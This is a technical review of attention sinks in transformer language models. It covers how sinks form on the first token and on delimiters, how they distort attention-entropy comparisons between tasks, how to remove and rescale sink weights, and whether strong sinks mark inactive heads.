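Because of the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so a head's output at that position is the token's own value vector. At later positions, the output is normally a weighted average of value vectors from that token and earlier ones.

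Averaging shrinks vectors that point in different directions, because the parts that differ partly cancel. Peng and colleagues model this with value vectors of length 1 and an average dot product of r between different tokens. The expected squared length of the output is then

r + (1 − r) Σ a(i, j)²

For the first token, the sum of squared weights is 1, so the expected squared length is also 1. For a query that spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens, the sum is 0.1, and if r is 0.5, the expected squared length is 0.55. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the measured length fell from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at the 65th.

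Li and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B, a few neurons in an early feedforward network respond strongly to the first token's unusual vector and barely to the vectors of other tokens. These neurons write to a few entries of the hidden state, which produces the massive activations, and the sink appears in the next attention layer.

The first token's attention output stands out in the earliest layers, before the sink forms. This is easy to confuse with a separate finding that the token has small value vectors in later layers, after its hidden state has become very large.

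Interventions support the claim that attending only to itself causes a token to become a sink. Li and colleagues blocked a token in the middle of a text from attending to other tokens, and it became a new sink. Kiya and colleagues did the same at position 16 in five models, without a BOS token. The share of heads with a sink there rose from 0.7% to 84% in Llama-2-7B and from 0% to 51% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B.

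Li and colleagues also produced a sink by amplifying the difference between a token's attention output and the average output. Making the whole output vector longer did not produce a sink, so the vector's length alone isn't the trigger.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) finds that even before training, when a model's parameters are random, the first token's representation has higher variance than those of other tokens. It suggests that training builds on this difference, although this remains a hypothesis.

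Sinks form differently in some models. In GPT-2, Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the sink to the position encoding, a learned vector for each position in the text. The first layer's feedforward network turns the first position's encoding into very large values. The resulting key then matches a constant that each head adds to all its queries, so the constant contributes the same amount to the first token's score for every query.

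The test used 300 samples of ordinary text, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. The first token received 56% of the attention on average. Giving it the second position's encoding reduced its share to 2%, and removing the constant from the queries reduced it to 25%. Erasing the first token's identity left its share at 56%.

Kiya and colleagues, by contrast, found that changing the position information in the first token's key had little effect in their five models. The results don't conflict, because those models use a different position encoding, called rotary encoding. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single circuit produces sinks in all models, because each component they identified in GPT-2 is absent from some other architecture that still forms sinks.

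### What sinks are for

The work on position explains how a sink forms on the first token, but not why training keeps producing sinks through different mechanisms. There are two competing explanations for this.

Gu and colleagues argue that the sink acts as a key bias, a fixed option that takes up attention without supplying information. They tested this by giving each head an extra learned key whose value vector was always zero. About 73% of heads then had a sink on the extra key. None had one on the first token, compared with 18% in the standard model. The modified model predicted text as well as the standard one.

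The sink moved back to the first token when the researchers gave the extra key a large fixed value vector. With the largest vector of one type, only 1.5% of heads had a sink on the extra key and 26% had one on the first token. This is good evidence that training favors putting attention weight where it has little effect on the output. The requirement that attention weights sum to one also matters, since sinks almost vanished when Gu and colleagues removed it.

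Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks protect the model from over-mixing. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to distinguish. A head that gives most of its weight to a sink mixes in little information from other tokens. The theory predicts stronger sinks in deeper models and in models trained on longer texts.

The evidence fits both predictions. Barbero and colleagues trained small models on the same total number of tokens but with different text lengths. Sinks were almost absent after training on 128-token texts and much more common after training on longer ones. In Llama 3.1, they found that the share of heads giving the BOS token more than 80% of their attention was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the 405-billion one. These models differ in width and number of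 heads as well as depth, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of depth. Gu and colleagues found that larger models had clearly more sinks in only one of the five families they examined.

In another test, Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". When they omitted the BOS token, the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors. The over-mixing explanation predicts this, but omitting the token may also disrupt the model in other ways.

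Over-mixing across layers can't be the whole explanation, because the one-layer model of Guo and colleagues also formed a sink. Most plausibly, heads need a way to add nothing, and this need grows with depth and text length, which would make the two explanations compatible. Both imply that much of the weight on a sink is not a sign that the model is using that token's content, which is what matters most for measuring attention.

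### When sinks move or vanish

Attention sinks persist on meaningless text, which suggests that they don't depend on meaning. When Gu and colleagues fed models random sequences of tokens, the sink metric fell only from 92% to 90% in Llama-2-7B and from 99% to 91% in Llama-3-8B. In both models it dropped to zero when the text was one token repeated. All the tokens then have identical hidden states, each with massive activations, so none stands out and the attention disperses.

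The position of the sink depends on the training data. Gu and colleagues found that when every training text had a fixed token in the second or third position, that token became the sink in place of the first token. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that when the fixed token was more than about 16 tokens from the start, the first token became the sink again.

The BOS token matters because researchers can easily include it in one experiment and omit it in another. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters with different uses of the BOS token, then tested them with and without it.

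| Use of BOS in training | Test input | Heads with a sink on the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Text only | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Always the first token | BOS and text | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Always the first token | Text only | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| At the start of each document | BOS and text | 83.33% | 2.67 |
| At the start of each document | Text only | 50.24% | 2.68 |

In the last two rows, tokens could attend only to others in the same document during training.

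When the BOS token was omitted, the model trained with it always in first position lost its sink. Its loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, equivalent to a rise in perplexity from about 15 to 1,900. This shows that the model had built its sink from that particular token, not that models in general need one, since the model trained without a BOS token predicted text just as well. An experimenter who drops the BOS token to remove the sink may therefore be measuring a model that can no longer predict text well.

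The last two rows are more worrying for comparisons of attention. Omitting the BOS token removed the sink from about a third of all heads but raised the loss by only 0.01, so a researcher would not have noticed the change from the model's performance.

Published models differ in the same way. Peng and colleagues found that omitting the BOS token lowered the sink metric from 94% to 89% in Llama-3.1-8B, with almost all of the change in the first two layers. In Mistral-7B, the metric fell from 87% to 2%. They attribute the difference between the models to Mistral's training, in which later tokens could not always attend to the first one.

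Moving the BOS token can also produce two sinks. When Kiya and colleagues swapped it with the 16th token in Llama-2-7B, 92% of heads had a sink on the new first token and 76% had one on the BOS token. These groups overlap because a head can pass the threshold for both. A token can therefore become a sink either because it is the BOS token or because it comes first.

### Sinks on full stops and newlines

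Delimiters can receive a large share of attention wherever they occur. Yu and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 examples from each of 18 datasets and recorded each time a head gave a token more than five times the average attention.

| Token | Share of high-attention cases |
|---|---|
| Start token | 48.2% |
| Full stop | 28.5% |
| Newline | 18.9% |
| Colon | 1.9% |
| "Answer" | 1.3% |

More than half of the cases therefore involved tokens other than the start token. "Answer" and colons were among them, which suggests that prompt templates contributed, since many question-answering prompts end with "Answer:". The figures are percentages of cases, so the 28.5% for full stops is not the share of attention they received.

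Delimiter sinks occur mostly in the middle layers. In 11 model families, *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found secondary sinks that first appear in middle layers, last for a varying number of layers and draw less attention than the main sink. Feedforward networks create them by turning a token's hidden state towards the main sink's direction. The main sink weakens at about the same depth, so measuring only the first token would miss part of the attention that sinks receive in those layers.

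Why particular delimiters become sinks is less clear than why the first token does. Guo and colleagues suggest that a full stop carries little meaning and does little to help predict later text. Frequency may also matter. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* found that punctuation marks in the translation model NLLB-200 received attention in proportion to their frequency in the training data, and that the tag identifying the language also drew heavy attention. Kiya and colleagues leave open whether their explanation of first-token sinks also applies to sinks that arise naturally later in a text.

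These later sinks do not always help the model. Yu and colleagues shifted some attention from them to the other tokens in one head at a time. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, improved in more than three quarters of cases. The protective role that Barbero and colleagues propose for the first token may therefore not apply to delimiters.

Sink locations can vary even more in language models that generate text by gradually filling in masked tokens. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that sinks in these models move during generation and often fall on punctuation, so a fixed list of sink positions would be unreliable.

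### Formatting, position and content

Sink mass varies with content, as the apostrophe head shows. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama-2-7B that is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia text. But two prompts that require the same reasoning can also differ in sink mass because one has a BOS token, more full stops or a template with several newlines.

Longer texts dilute the attention on a sink, as they do for any favoured token. Real sinks are often strong enough to withstand much of this dilution, so the first token can still hold over half the attention after 4,096 tokens. But Gu and colleagues found that their sink metric tended to fall as texts got longer.

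They also found that the metric hardly changed across 17 kinds of text. This doesn't rule out sinks as a cause of differences between tasks, because the metric records only whether a head's average weight on the first token exceeds 0.3, and the texts were all the same length. The metric can stay constant while sink mass changes considerably within each head, and it ignores delimiters. Researchers comparing attention entropy between tasks therefore need to measure the sink mass itself, on the same prompts and at the same query positions as the entropy.

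## How does a sink change the entropy of an attention head?

A sink usually lowers a head's attention entropy because it concentrates weight on one token. The size of the effect depends on the sink mass s and on how the head divides the rest of its attention.

### Separating the sink from the content

Suppose a query gives weight s to a single sink and divides the remaining 1 − s among the content tokens. The weight on content token j is then (1 − s) p(j), where the p(j) are the rescaled weights, which sum to one. Their entropy is the content entropy, C. Shannon's formula gives

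H = −s log s − Σ (1 − s) p(j) [log(1 − s) + log p(j)]

Because the p(j) sum to one, this simplifies to

H = h(s) + (1 − s) C

where h(s) = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s). The term h(s) is the entropy of the split between sink and content. It is zero when s is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, log 2 or 0.69 nats, when s is 0.5. The equation is exact for every query.

To see which way a change in sink mass pushes the total, hold C fixed and differentiate:

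dH/ds = log((1 − s) / s) − C

For a fixed content entropy C, total entropy rises with the sink's weight s until s reaches 1 / (1 + e^C), then falls. If a head spreads its content attention evenly over 50 tokens, e^C is 50 and the turning point is 1/51, or about 0.02. Content entropy can't be negative, so the turning point is never above 0.5. Once a query gives a sink more than half its weight, adding more lowers the total entropy.

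Many heads are in that range. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) found that the first token received on average 63% of the attention in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 71% in Llama-3.1-8B.

Below the turning point, increasing the sink mass raises total entropy. A head that gives all its content attention to one token has a content entropy of zero. If its sink mass rises from 0 to 0.5, its total entropy rises from 0 to 0.69 nats, although the head is no less selective about content.

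A head that puts nearly all its weight on one position has low entropy wherever that position is, so low entropy has more than one possible cause. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) uses entropy near zero to detect sinks, but a researcher comparing tasks could easily take the same value as evidence that the model is attending to the relevant word.

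### False differences and hidden ones

The table applies the formula to two pairs of hypothetical tasks.

| Task | Sink mass s | Content entropy C | Total entropy H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 3.91 | 0.716 |
| B | 0.6 | 3.91 | 2.238 |
| C | 0.95 | 3.91 | 0.394 |
| D | 0.95 | 1.96 | 0.297 |

On tasks A and B, the head spreads its content attention evenly over 50 tokens. Only the sink mass differs, but the total entropy is three times as high on task B. These entropies are equivalent to spreading all attention evenly over about 2 tokens on task A and 9 on task B. A researcher who saw only the totals would conclude that the head spreads its attention more widely on task B, although it spreads its content attention the same way on both tasks.

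Tasks C and D show the reverse problem. Their content entropies correspond to 50 tokens and about 7, but their total entropies differ by just 0.10 nats because only 5% of the weight is on content. Raising the sink mass on task C from 0.95 to 0.964 would lower its total by the same amount, so a small change in the sink can look the same as a sevenfold narrowing of attention to content.

A second sink also changes the total. With several sinks, the formula gains a term:

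H = h(s) + s S + (1 − s) C

Here s is the combined weight on all sinks and S is the entropy of how that weight is divided among them. If task A's sink mass of 0.9 is split evenly between the first token and a newline, S is log 2 and the total entropy rises by 0.62 nats, from 0.72 to 1.34, even though every content token keeps the same weight. A two-to-one split would add 0.57 nats, and four equal sinks would add 1.25.

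### How formatting could change the sink mass

Experimenters often present different tasks in different formats. A factual question may be a single sentence, while a mathematics problem has numbered steps and code has line breaks and indentation. If formatting changes the sink mass or the number of sinks, it can also change the entropy.

According to Peng and colleagues, Llama and Mistral models place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before every text, while Qwen and Pythia models do not. Omitting this token almost eliminates the first-token sink in Mistral-7B, so a comparison between two sets of prompts would be unreliable if only one set included it.

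A duplicate BOS token, which can occur when a prompt template and the tokenizer each add one, is harder to notice. Peng and colleagues found that repeating the BOS token once raised the loss of Llama-3.1-8B only from 2.66 to 2.68, so the mistake would hardly affect the model's predictions, though it might change its attention. Kiya and colleagues gave models sequences that opened with several copies of one random token, followed by a different token. In Llama-3.2-3B, sinks formed on the copies. If two BOS tokens share the sink mass in the same way, the duplicate alone could add up to 0.62 nats to the head's entropy at a sink mass of 0.9.

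Chat templates, the fixed text that software wraps around a user's message, such as markers showing who is speaking, are another source of sinks. In DeepSeek-14B, *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* found that two template tokens right after the BOS token became sinks at the same layer as BOS and lasted for as many layers. Stronger evidence comes from a different kind of model, the image generator Qwen-Image. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) gave it the prompt "An apple", which has two content tokens and five template tokens. The template received 76% of the attention that the image tokens gave to the text.

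Newlines and punctuation can matter too, since full stops and newlines made up almost half of the high-attention cases that Yu and colleagues counted. Code has many newlines, and mathematics has decimal points. The count did not separate decimal points from the full stops that end sentences, so it is unclear whether a model treats the point in "2.5" as a sink.

Long mathematical solutions may also contain sinks that short prompts lack. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* examined model-written reasoning on mathematics problems. In DeepSeek-14B, tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 behaved normally until layer 22 and then became sinks. Such sinks lasted from 2 to 22 layers. They were absent or very weak in small base models, and they were more prominent in Qwen2-Math, which had further training on mathematical data, than in Qwen2. The study used only mathematical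 reasoning, so it can't show whether mathematics produces more of these sinks than other long texts.

All these studies measured how much attention particular tokens receive or how many heads have a sink. None changed the format of a question and recorded the effect on entropy. The algebra shows that a change in sink mass must alter entropy unless something else offsets it, but not how far a template or a few newlines move the sink mass in a given model. Measuring that requires running the same questions in both formats.

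Two experiments in *Integral Transformer* (Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2025) come closer to linking sinks and entropy in real models. They compare a standard transformer with several variants designed to give less attention to uninformative tokens. At 1.2 billion parameters, the standard model gave its highest weights to special tokens and punctuation, and two variants moved some of this weight to other words. At 125 million parameters, the standard model also had the lowest attention entropy. The formula predicts low entropy when sink mass is high, but the models were trained separately and compute attention differently, so sinks may not be the only cause.

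Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, instead altered a trained model while it ran. At one layer, they let the BOS token attend to the whole prompt instead of only to itself, so that it carried information about the input. The BOS token then received less attention, and content tokens received more. The prompt and the model's parameters stayed the same, which shows that sink mass can change without any change in the task. But the model's answers improved on many reasoning tests, so the intervention did not affect the sink alone.

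### Removing sinks and rescaling the rest

The usual remedy is to calculate the content entropy by dropping the sink tokens from the recorded attention weights, rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one and taking their entropy. Researchers should run the model on the normal prompt and remove the sinks afterwards. Barbero and colleagues found that deleting the BOS token from the prompt can badly damage a model's predictions. The model may also use another token as a sink.

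Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured attention entropy in Llama models on educational web pages, with and without the first token. Excluding it raised the average from 1.21 to 2.61 nats in Llama-3.1-8B, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 14 tokens instead of 3. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 1.40 to 2.42 nats. Excluding the first token therefore changed which model had the more diffuse attention, from the smaller to the larger.

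These averages don't fit the formula exactly, because it holds for each query and not for averages. Putting the 8-billion-parameter model's average sink mass and content entropy into it gives 1.37 nats instead of 1.21. Sink mass varies between queries, so the average of h(s) is lower than h of the average sink mass. Researchers should therefore calculate all the terms for each query and head before averaging.

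*Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* recomputed a comparison between two conditions, which is closer to a comparison of tasks. It studied attention from the translation to the source sentence in the translation model NLLB-200. In one condition, the model received the correct translation up to the current word. In the other, it continued from its own output. The paper measured how similar the average attention over the source sentence was to a perfectly even spread, which is related to entropy but not the same measure.

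| | Correct translation given | Model's own output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 36.7% | 28.7% | 8.0 points |
| Content tokens only | 70.7% | 53.8% | 16.9 points |

In the four African languages that the study examined, between 83% and 91% of the attention was on tokens without content. Removing these tokens more than doubled the gap between the two similarities, and the paper presents this as a real difference that the sinks had masked. But both similarities also nearly doubled, so the gap grew only from 22% to 24% of the higher one.

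The study also reports content entropies of 6.5 to 6.9 bits. These can't be correct for single queries, because the source sentences averaged 22.4 tokens, for which the maximum is about 4.5 bits. The reported share of attention on content tokens is also inconsistent, at 9% to 17% in one table and 30% to 35% in a later passage. The study is good evidence that removing sinks can matter a great deal, but weaker evidence for its particular findings about languages.

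Some rescalings leave sinks in place. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared attention entropy on coherent and incoherent Dutch stories. It dropped the weight each query gave to its own token and rescaled the rest, but its formula keeps the first token, so a sink there still affects the entropy. The design does reduce the risk from formatting, because the stories differed in as little as one noun. The top-k and fixed-position entropies in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* are also computed from rescaled weights, but both usually include a first-token sink.

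### Which tokens to remove

The simplest rule for handling sinks is to drop the first token or the first few. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), which uses attention to set each token's weight in training, applies a similar rule, resetting the weights of the first few tokens of a response to the average and rescaling the others. The rule is easy to reproduce, but it works only if the sinks are where the researcher expects them.

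In NLLB-200, the main attention sink is at the end of the source sentence, not the first token. Each source sentence begins with a language tag and ends with an end-of-text token. The language tags received about 2% of the attention, and the special tokens, mainly the end-of-text token, received 78% to 87%. Dropping the first token would therefore have removed almost none of the sink mass.

If a correction misses a delimiter that acts as a sink, the corrected result can be worse than the original. For example, the earlier head puts 90% of its weight on sinks and spreads the other 10% evenly over 50 content tokens. The first token is the only sink on one task, while the first token and a newline get 45% each on the other.

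| | First token is the only sink | First token and newline share the sink mass |
|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | 0.72 | 1.34 |
| After dropping the first token | 3.91 | 1.18 |
| After dropping both sinks | 3.91 | 3.91 |

Removing the first token leaves the newline with 82% of the remaining weight on the second task. The entropy meant to measure attention to content then falls to 1.18 nats, even though the head divides its attention among the content tokens in the same proportions on both tasks. Removing only the first token therefore increases the false difference between the tasks from 0.62 to 2.73 nats and reverses its direction.

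A rule based on attention, such as the threshold that Yu and colleagues use, can find sinks anywhere in a text, but it can also remove content tokens that receive high attention because they are relevant. If a mathematics prompt makes many heads focus on one number, the rule may discard that number as a sink, and with it the difference the researcher was looking for. As Su and colleagues stress, high attention alone doesn't identify a sink, so it should be only the first of two tests.

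The second test uses a token's hidden state. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* counts a token as a sink if its hidden state and the BOS token's hidden state at the same layer have a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone use the same threshold in their experiments on removing tokens. This test doesn't depend on the head's attention weights, and it can detect a token that becomes a sink only in the middle layers. But it needs a reliable sink for comparison, which may be missing if the model has no BOS token or has lost its first-token sink.

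*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* found that template tokens draw attention as sinks do, but its interventions indicate that they also hold information about the prompt's meaning. Removing every template token could therefore discard attention that the model uses.

Even ordinary sinks may not be completely inert. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* reports that zeroing the first token's value vector caused a negligible loss of performance, but Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that shrinking that vector in Llama-3.1-8B steadily made predictions worse. Content entropy describes how a head divides its attention among the other tokens. It doesn't depend on the sink being inert, but it leaves out whatever the sink adds to the output.

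Because these rules can disagree, researchers should report the result under more than one. They should choose the rules before comparing the tasks and apply them separately at each layer. If a difference in content entropy appears only when colons count as sinks, it depends on how the researchers classify colons.

### When little weight remains on the content

Content entropy is least reliable in heads with the strongest sinks. At a sink mass of 0.99, rescaling multiplies every remaining weight by 100. A dormant head may spread the remaining 1% of its attention evenly over the text in one task and concentrate it on a single word in another. The content entropies would differ by several nats, but the head would contribute almost nothing to the output in either task.

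Rescaling also magnifies the effect of misidentifying a sink. Suppose a researcher wrongly counts a colon as content. The colon receives 1% of a query's attention, and the rest of the content attention is spread evenly over 50 tokens. If the known sinks hold 50% of the attention, the colon has a fiftieth of what remains, and the content entropy rises by 0.02 nats. If they hold 98%, the colon has half of what remains, and the content entropy falls from 3.91 to 2.65 nats.

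Rounding can also cause errors. Many language models use a number format called bfloat16, which has no values between about 0.996 and 1. A sink mass of 0.999 is therefore rounded to 1, and subtracting it from 1 gives 0 instead of 0.001. It is safer to add up the content weights directly and to calculate the softmax at higher precision.

Researchers can handle weak content attention by excluding queries whose content weight is below some minimum, such as 5%. This removes the noisiest values but can create a new bias. If a head is dormant on factual questions and active on mathematics, the rule drops it from the factual average but keeps it in the mathematics average, so the two averages describe different sets of heads. Researchers should report how many queries they excluded for each task, or compare only heads that meet the minimum on both.

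Another option is to weight each content entropy by the attention that remains:

weighted content entropy = Σ (1 − s) C / Σ (1 − s)

The sums run over queries and heads. A query with half its attention on content counts fifty times as much as one with 1%. This limits the influence of dormant heads without a cutoff, but the averaging weights depend on sink mass. So if the tasks make different heads active, the weighted average can differ even when no head changes its content entropy.

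### Reporting both quantities

No single corrected figure can replace the total entropy, because content entropy leaves out how much attention the content received. It is better to report sink mass and content entropy separately for each task, along with the rule for identifying sinks. If there is more than one sink, the entropy of how attention is divided among them should also be reported.

With one sink, the formula also allows an exact split of a difference in total entropy. For tasks A and B, with a bar marking the average of the two:

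H(A) − H(B) = [h(s_A) − h(s_B) − (s_A − s_B) C̄] + (1 − s̄)(C_A − C_B)

The part in square brackets comes from the sink mass, and the last term comes from the content entropy. Suppose s is 0.9 and C is 3.91 on task A, while s is 0.6 and C is 3.00 on task B. The total entropy is 1.16 nats lower on task A, with the sink mass contributing −1.38 nats and the content entropy +0.23. The total is lower on task A because the sink is stronger, even though attention to content is more diffuse.

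The same calculation roughly explains the reversal in the Llama models. Reported total entropy was 0.19 nats lower in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter model. Based on the published averages, the difference in sink mass contributes about −0.25 nats and the difference in content entropy about +0.06. Their sum, −0.18, is close to the reported difference, but a precise split would require the values for each query.

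## Can the attention on a sink itself say something about the task?

Attention on a sink can reflect the task, because a head tends to attend to the sink when it has nothing useful to add. If a head does this on prose but not on code, the change in sink attention reflects a real difference in which heads the model uses. Removing the sink as noise would then discard that finding. Experiments that switch heads off support this argument for some heads, but they also show that a strong sink does not reliably indicate an inactive head.

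### A head that works only on some tokens

The simplest case is the one-layer model of Guo and colleagues, whose single head copies a character after each trigger ("t", "e" or a space). They call this task Bigram-Backcopy. On a trigger, the head attends mostly to the character to be copied and is active, meaning that it adds a significant amount to the token's hidden state. On other characters, it attends mostly to the start token and is dormant.

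Zeroing the head harmed only copying. When Guo and colleagues zeroed the feedforward network instead, the other predictions became almost random, but copying stayed well above chance.

In this model, the sink mass at a position therefore largely indicates which of the two sub-tasks the position requires. The match is imperfect because a few non-trigger characters had other attention patterns and triggers sometimes served as sinks.

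*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax models need a sink to solve a task in which they must act at a trigger and output nothing elsewhere. Any one-layer softmax model that solves this task almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on the BOS token at every non-trigger position. For deeper models, the proof shows only that at least one layer must do so at some non-trigger position. A model that replaces the softmax with ReLU, a function that can set every weight to zero, can solve the same task without a sink. When Guo and colleagues trained their own model with ReLU attention, it likewise learned both sub-tasks without forming a sink.

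### Active on code, dormant on prose

Guo and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in Llama 2-7B. They gave the model samples from the GitHub and Wikipedia parts of RedPajama, a public collection of training text. Head 25 of layer 16 put most of its attention on the first token in the Wikipedia samples, but attended to many tokens in the GitHub samples, which resemble code.

Zeroing the head made the model's predictions much worse on GitHub text but hardly changed them on Wikipedia text. The attention maps alone could not have established this, because they show that the head's attention weights differ between the two kinds of text without showing how much its output affects the predictions.

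Guo and colleagues chose head 25 because its behaviour was easy to interpret, so the example shows that such heads exist but not how common they are. Head 28 of the same layer showed the reverse pattern and was more dormant on code than on prose. Head 20 was dormant on some inputs and active on others, with no visible difference between code and prose. Averaging over all heads would partly cancel out the changes in heads 25 and 28.

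The experiment also doesn't show what about code activates head 25. GitHub text differs from Wikipedia text in its line breaks, indentation and brackets as well as in its content. The zeroing result doesn't settle this, because many of the tokens in code are layout, and removing a head that only helped to predict indentation would also raise the loss on code. Measuring the rise separately for layout tokens and other tokens would help show whether the head does more than predict layout.

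Delimiters complicate the comparison further. On prose, Llama 2-7B tends to have two sinks, the BOS token and the first delimiter, while Llama 3.1-8B has only the BOS token. Guo and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from training on code, where delimiters carry more meaning. Code made up about 17% of Llama 3.1's training text and at most 8% of Llama 2's. If so, a full stop that acts as a sink in one model could carry meaning in another.

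### Evidence from other models

The code and prose result dates from 2024 and concerns a model released in 2023. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) has since found a similar switch in the induction heads of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. On ordinary text, they put nearly all their attention weight on the BOS token.

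The researchers then gave the models a BOS token followed by a random sequence of tokens and an exact repeat of that sequence. The induction heads still attended to the BOS token during the first sequence, then attended back to that sequence during the repeat. The more strongly a head behaved as an induction head, the more its attention pattern tended to change, with correlations of 0.43 in GPT-2, 0.44 in Pythia and 0.18 in Llama. Heads that attend to the previous token were already active on ordinary text and did not show this change.

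This comparison is cleaner than code against prose because both copies contain the same tokens in the same order, so differences in punctuation or line breaks can't explain the switch. The second copy comes later in the prompt, but a change in position alone would not make a head attend to the matching place in the first copy.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on Mistral-7B that supports the idea that attention on a sink lets a head add little to the output. The experiment took the weight a head gave to its sink and spread it evenly over the 64 most recent tokens. In the layers tested, this did more harm than zeroing the head. Without a sink, an inactive head would therefore add unwanted content to the output.

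### Does a strong sink mean that a head is inactive?

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested this on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They gave every head six scores: its average weight on the first token, its average attention entropy, two measures of the length of its value vectors and two of the length of its output. They also divided each score by its average across the head's layer, for twelve scores in all.

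For each input, they zeroed the heads that a score marked as inactive and recorded the model's accuracy. They then raised the number of zeroed heads until accuracy moved more than 1% from the original. With a better score, more heads can be zeroed before this happens. The table gives the average share of the models' heads that could be zeroed within this limit.

| Benchmark | Chosen by first-token weight | Chosen by the best other score |
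|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 4.6% | 12.2% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 10.0% | 21.4% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 6.9% | 14.5% |

The right-hand column has an advantage because it takes the best of eleven scores for each model. But output length also does well by itself. In the three models for which the study lists it separately on MMLU, output length relative to the layer average picked out 8.6% of heads on average, compared with 2.6% for first-token weight.

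Low attention entropy did not give the best result for any of the 14 models on any of the three benchmarks. A head with very concentrated attention may therefore still be doing necessary work, which matters when comparing tasks.

First-token weight also picked out mostly different heads from the other scores. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used each score to mark about 10% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Apart from the layer-adjusted version of first-token weight, every score shared less than 19% of its choices with first-token weight. Choosing at random would have given an overlap of about 10%.

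The mismatch has at least two causes. The sink may be on another token, as in Qwen2.5-7B, which tends to use the second. A head can also produce almost no output without any sink, if it spreads its attention over tokens with small value vectors. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* reports that some newer models, such as DeepSeek-V4, have a built-in sink parameter and still give the first token a good deal of attention. For those models, a measure of sink mass has to include both the parameter and the first token.

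A second study gives more support to reading sinks as a sign that a head is inactive. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) measured each head's average attention to the BOS token on MMLU questions, then removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a head with high BOS attention hardly ever changed MMLU accuracy, while removing one with low BOS attention had more variable effects and sometimes lowered it.

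Removing any one head from a model with a thousand often does little harm, so removing many at once is a more demanding test. Sok and colleagues removed the highest-scoring heads together, without retraining the model, and measured accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests and perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Share removed | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
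| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% → 64.1% | 10.2 → 11.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% → 64.3% | 17.3 → 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% → 69.4% | 10.2 → 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3% → 63.1% | 7.7 → 20.6 |

At 12.5%, the models lost very little. At 25%, Llama-3.1-8B did clearly worse, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 65.3% to 52.4%. A rival method, which chooses what to remove by the sizes of weights and activations, raised Llama's perplexity less, to 10.8, but lowered its average accuracy more, to 57.2%. So at least some of the heads with strong sinks were helping Llama predict ordinary text, possibly because Sok and colleagues selected the heads on MMLU questions and then removed them for every text. A head that is dormant on exam questions may be active on an encyclopedia article, just as head 25 in Llama 2 is dormant on prose and active on code.

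The link between strong sinks and removable heads was most consistent in the deeper layers. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, removing a head sometimes lowered accuracy even though BOS scores were fairly high. The other two models had low scores in their early layers, but removing a head there did little harm.

Together, the two studies suggest that a head with a strong sink in a deep layer is often dispensable on the input where the sink appears, but that many dispensable heads have no first-token sink. Sink mass is a reasonable way to find candidate inactive heads, but confirming that a head is inactive requires measuring its output or, better, ablating it.

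### Sinks that carry information

Some sinks do affect a head's output, although the argument so far assumes that they add almost nothing to it. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of a sink in vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. In the first, the sink has a tiny value vector and the head does nothing. In the second, called broadcast, the value vector is of ordinary length and the head adds the same information to many tokens at once, though its attention map can look identical to one from the first.

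The length of the sink's value vector tells the two apart. If a sink receives at least 1 − ε of a query's weight and the head's output has length at most δ, then

|v(sink)| ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

where V is the length of the longest value vector. For a sink with 95% of the weight and an output no longer than 1% of V, the sink's value vector can be at most about 6% of V. A strong sink with a longer value vector than this must be adding more to the output.

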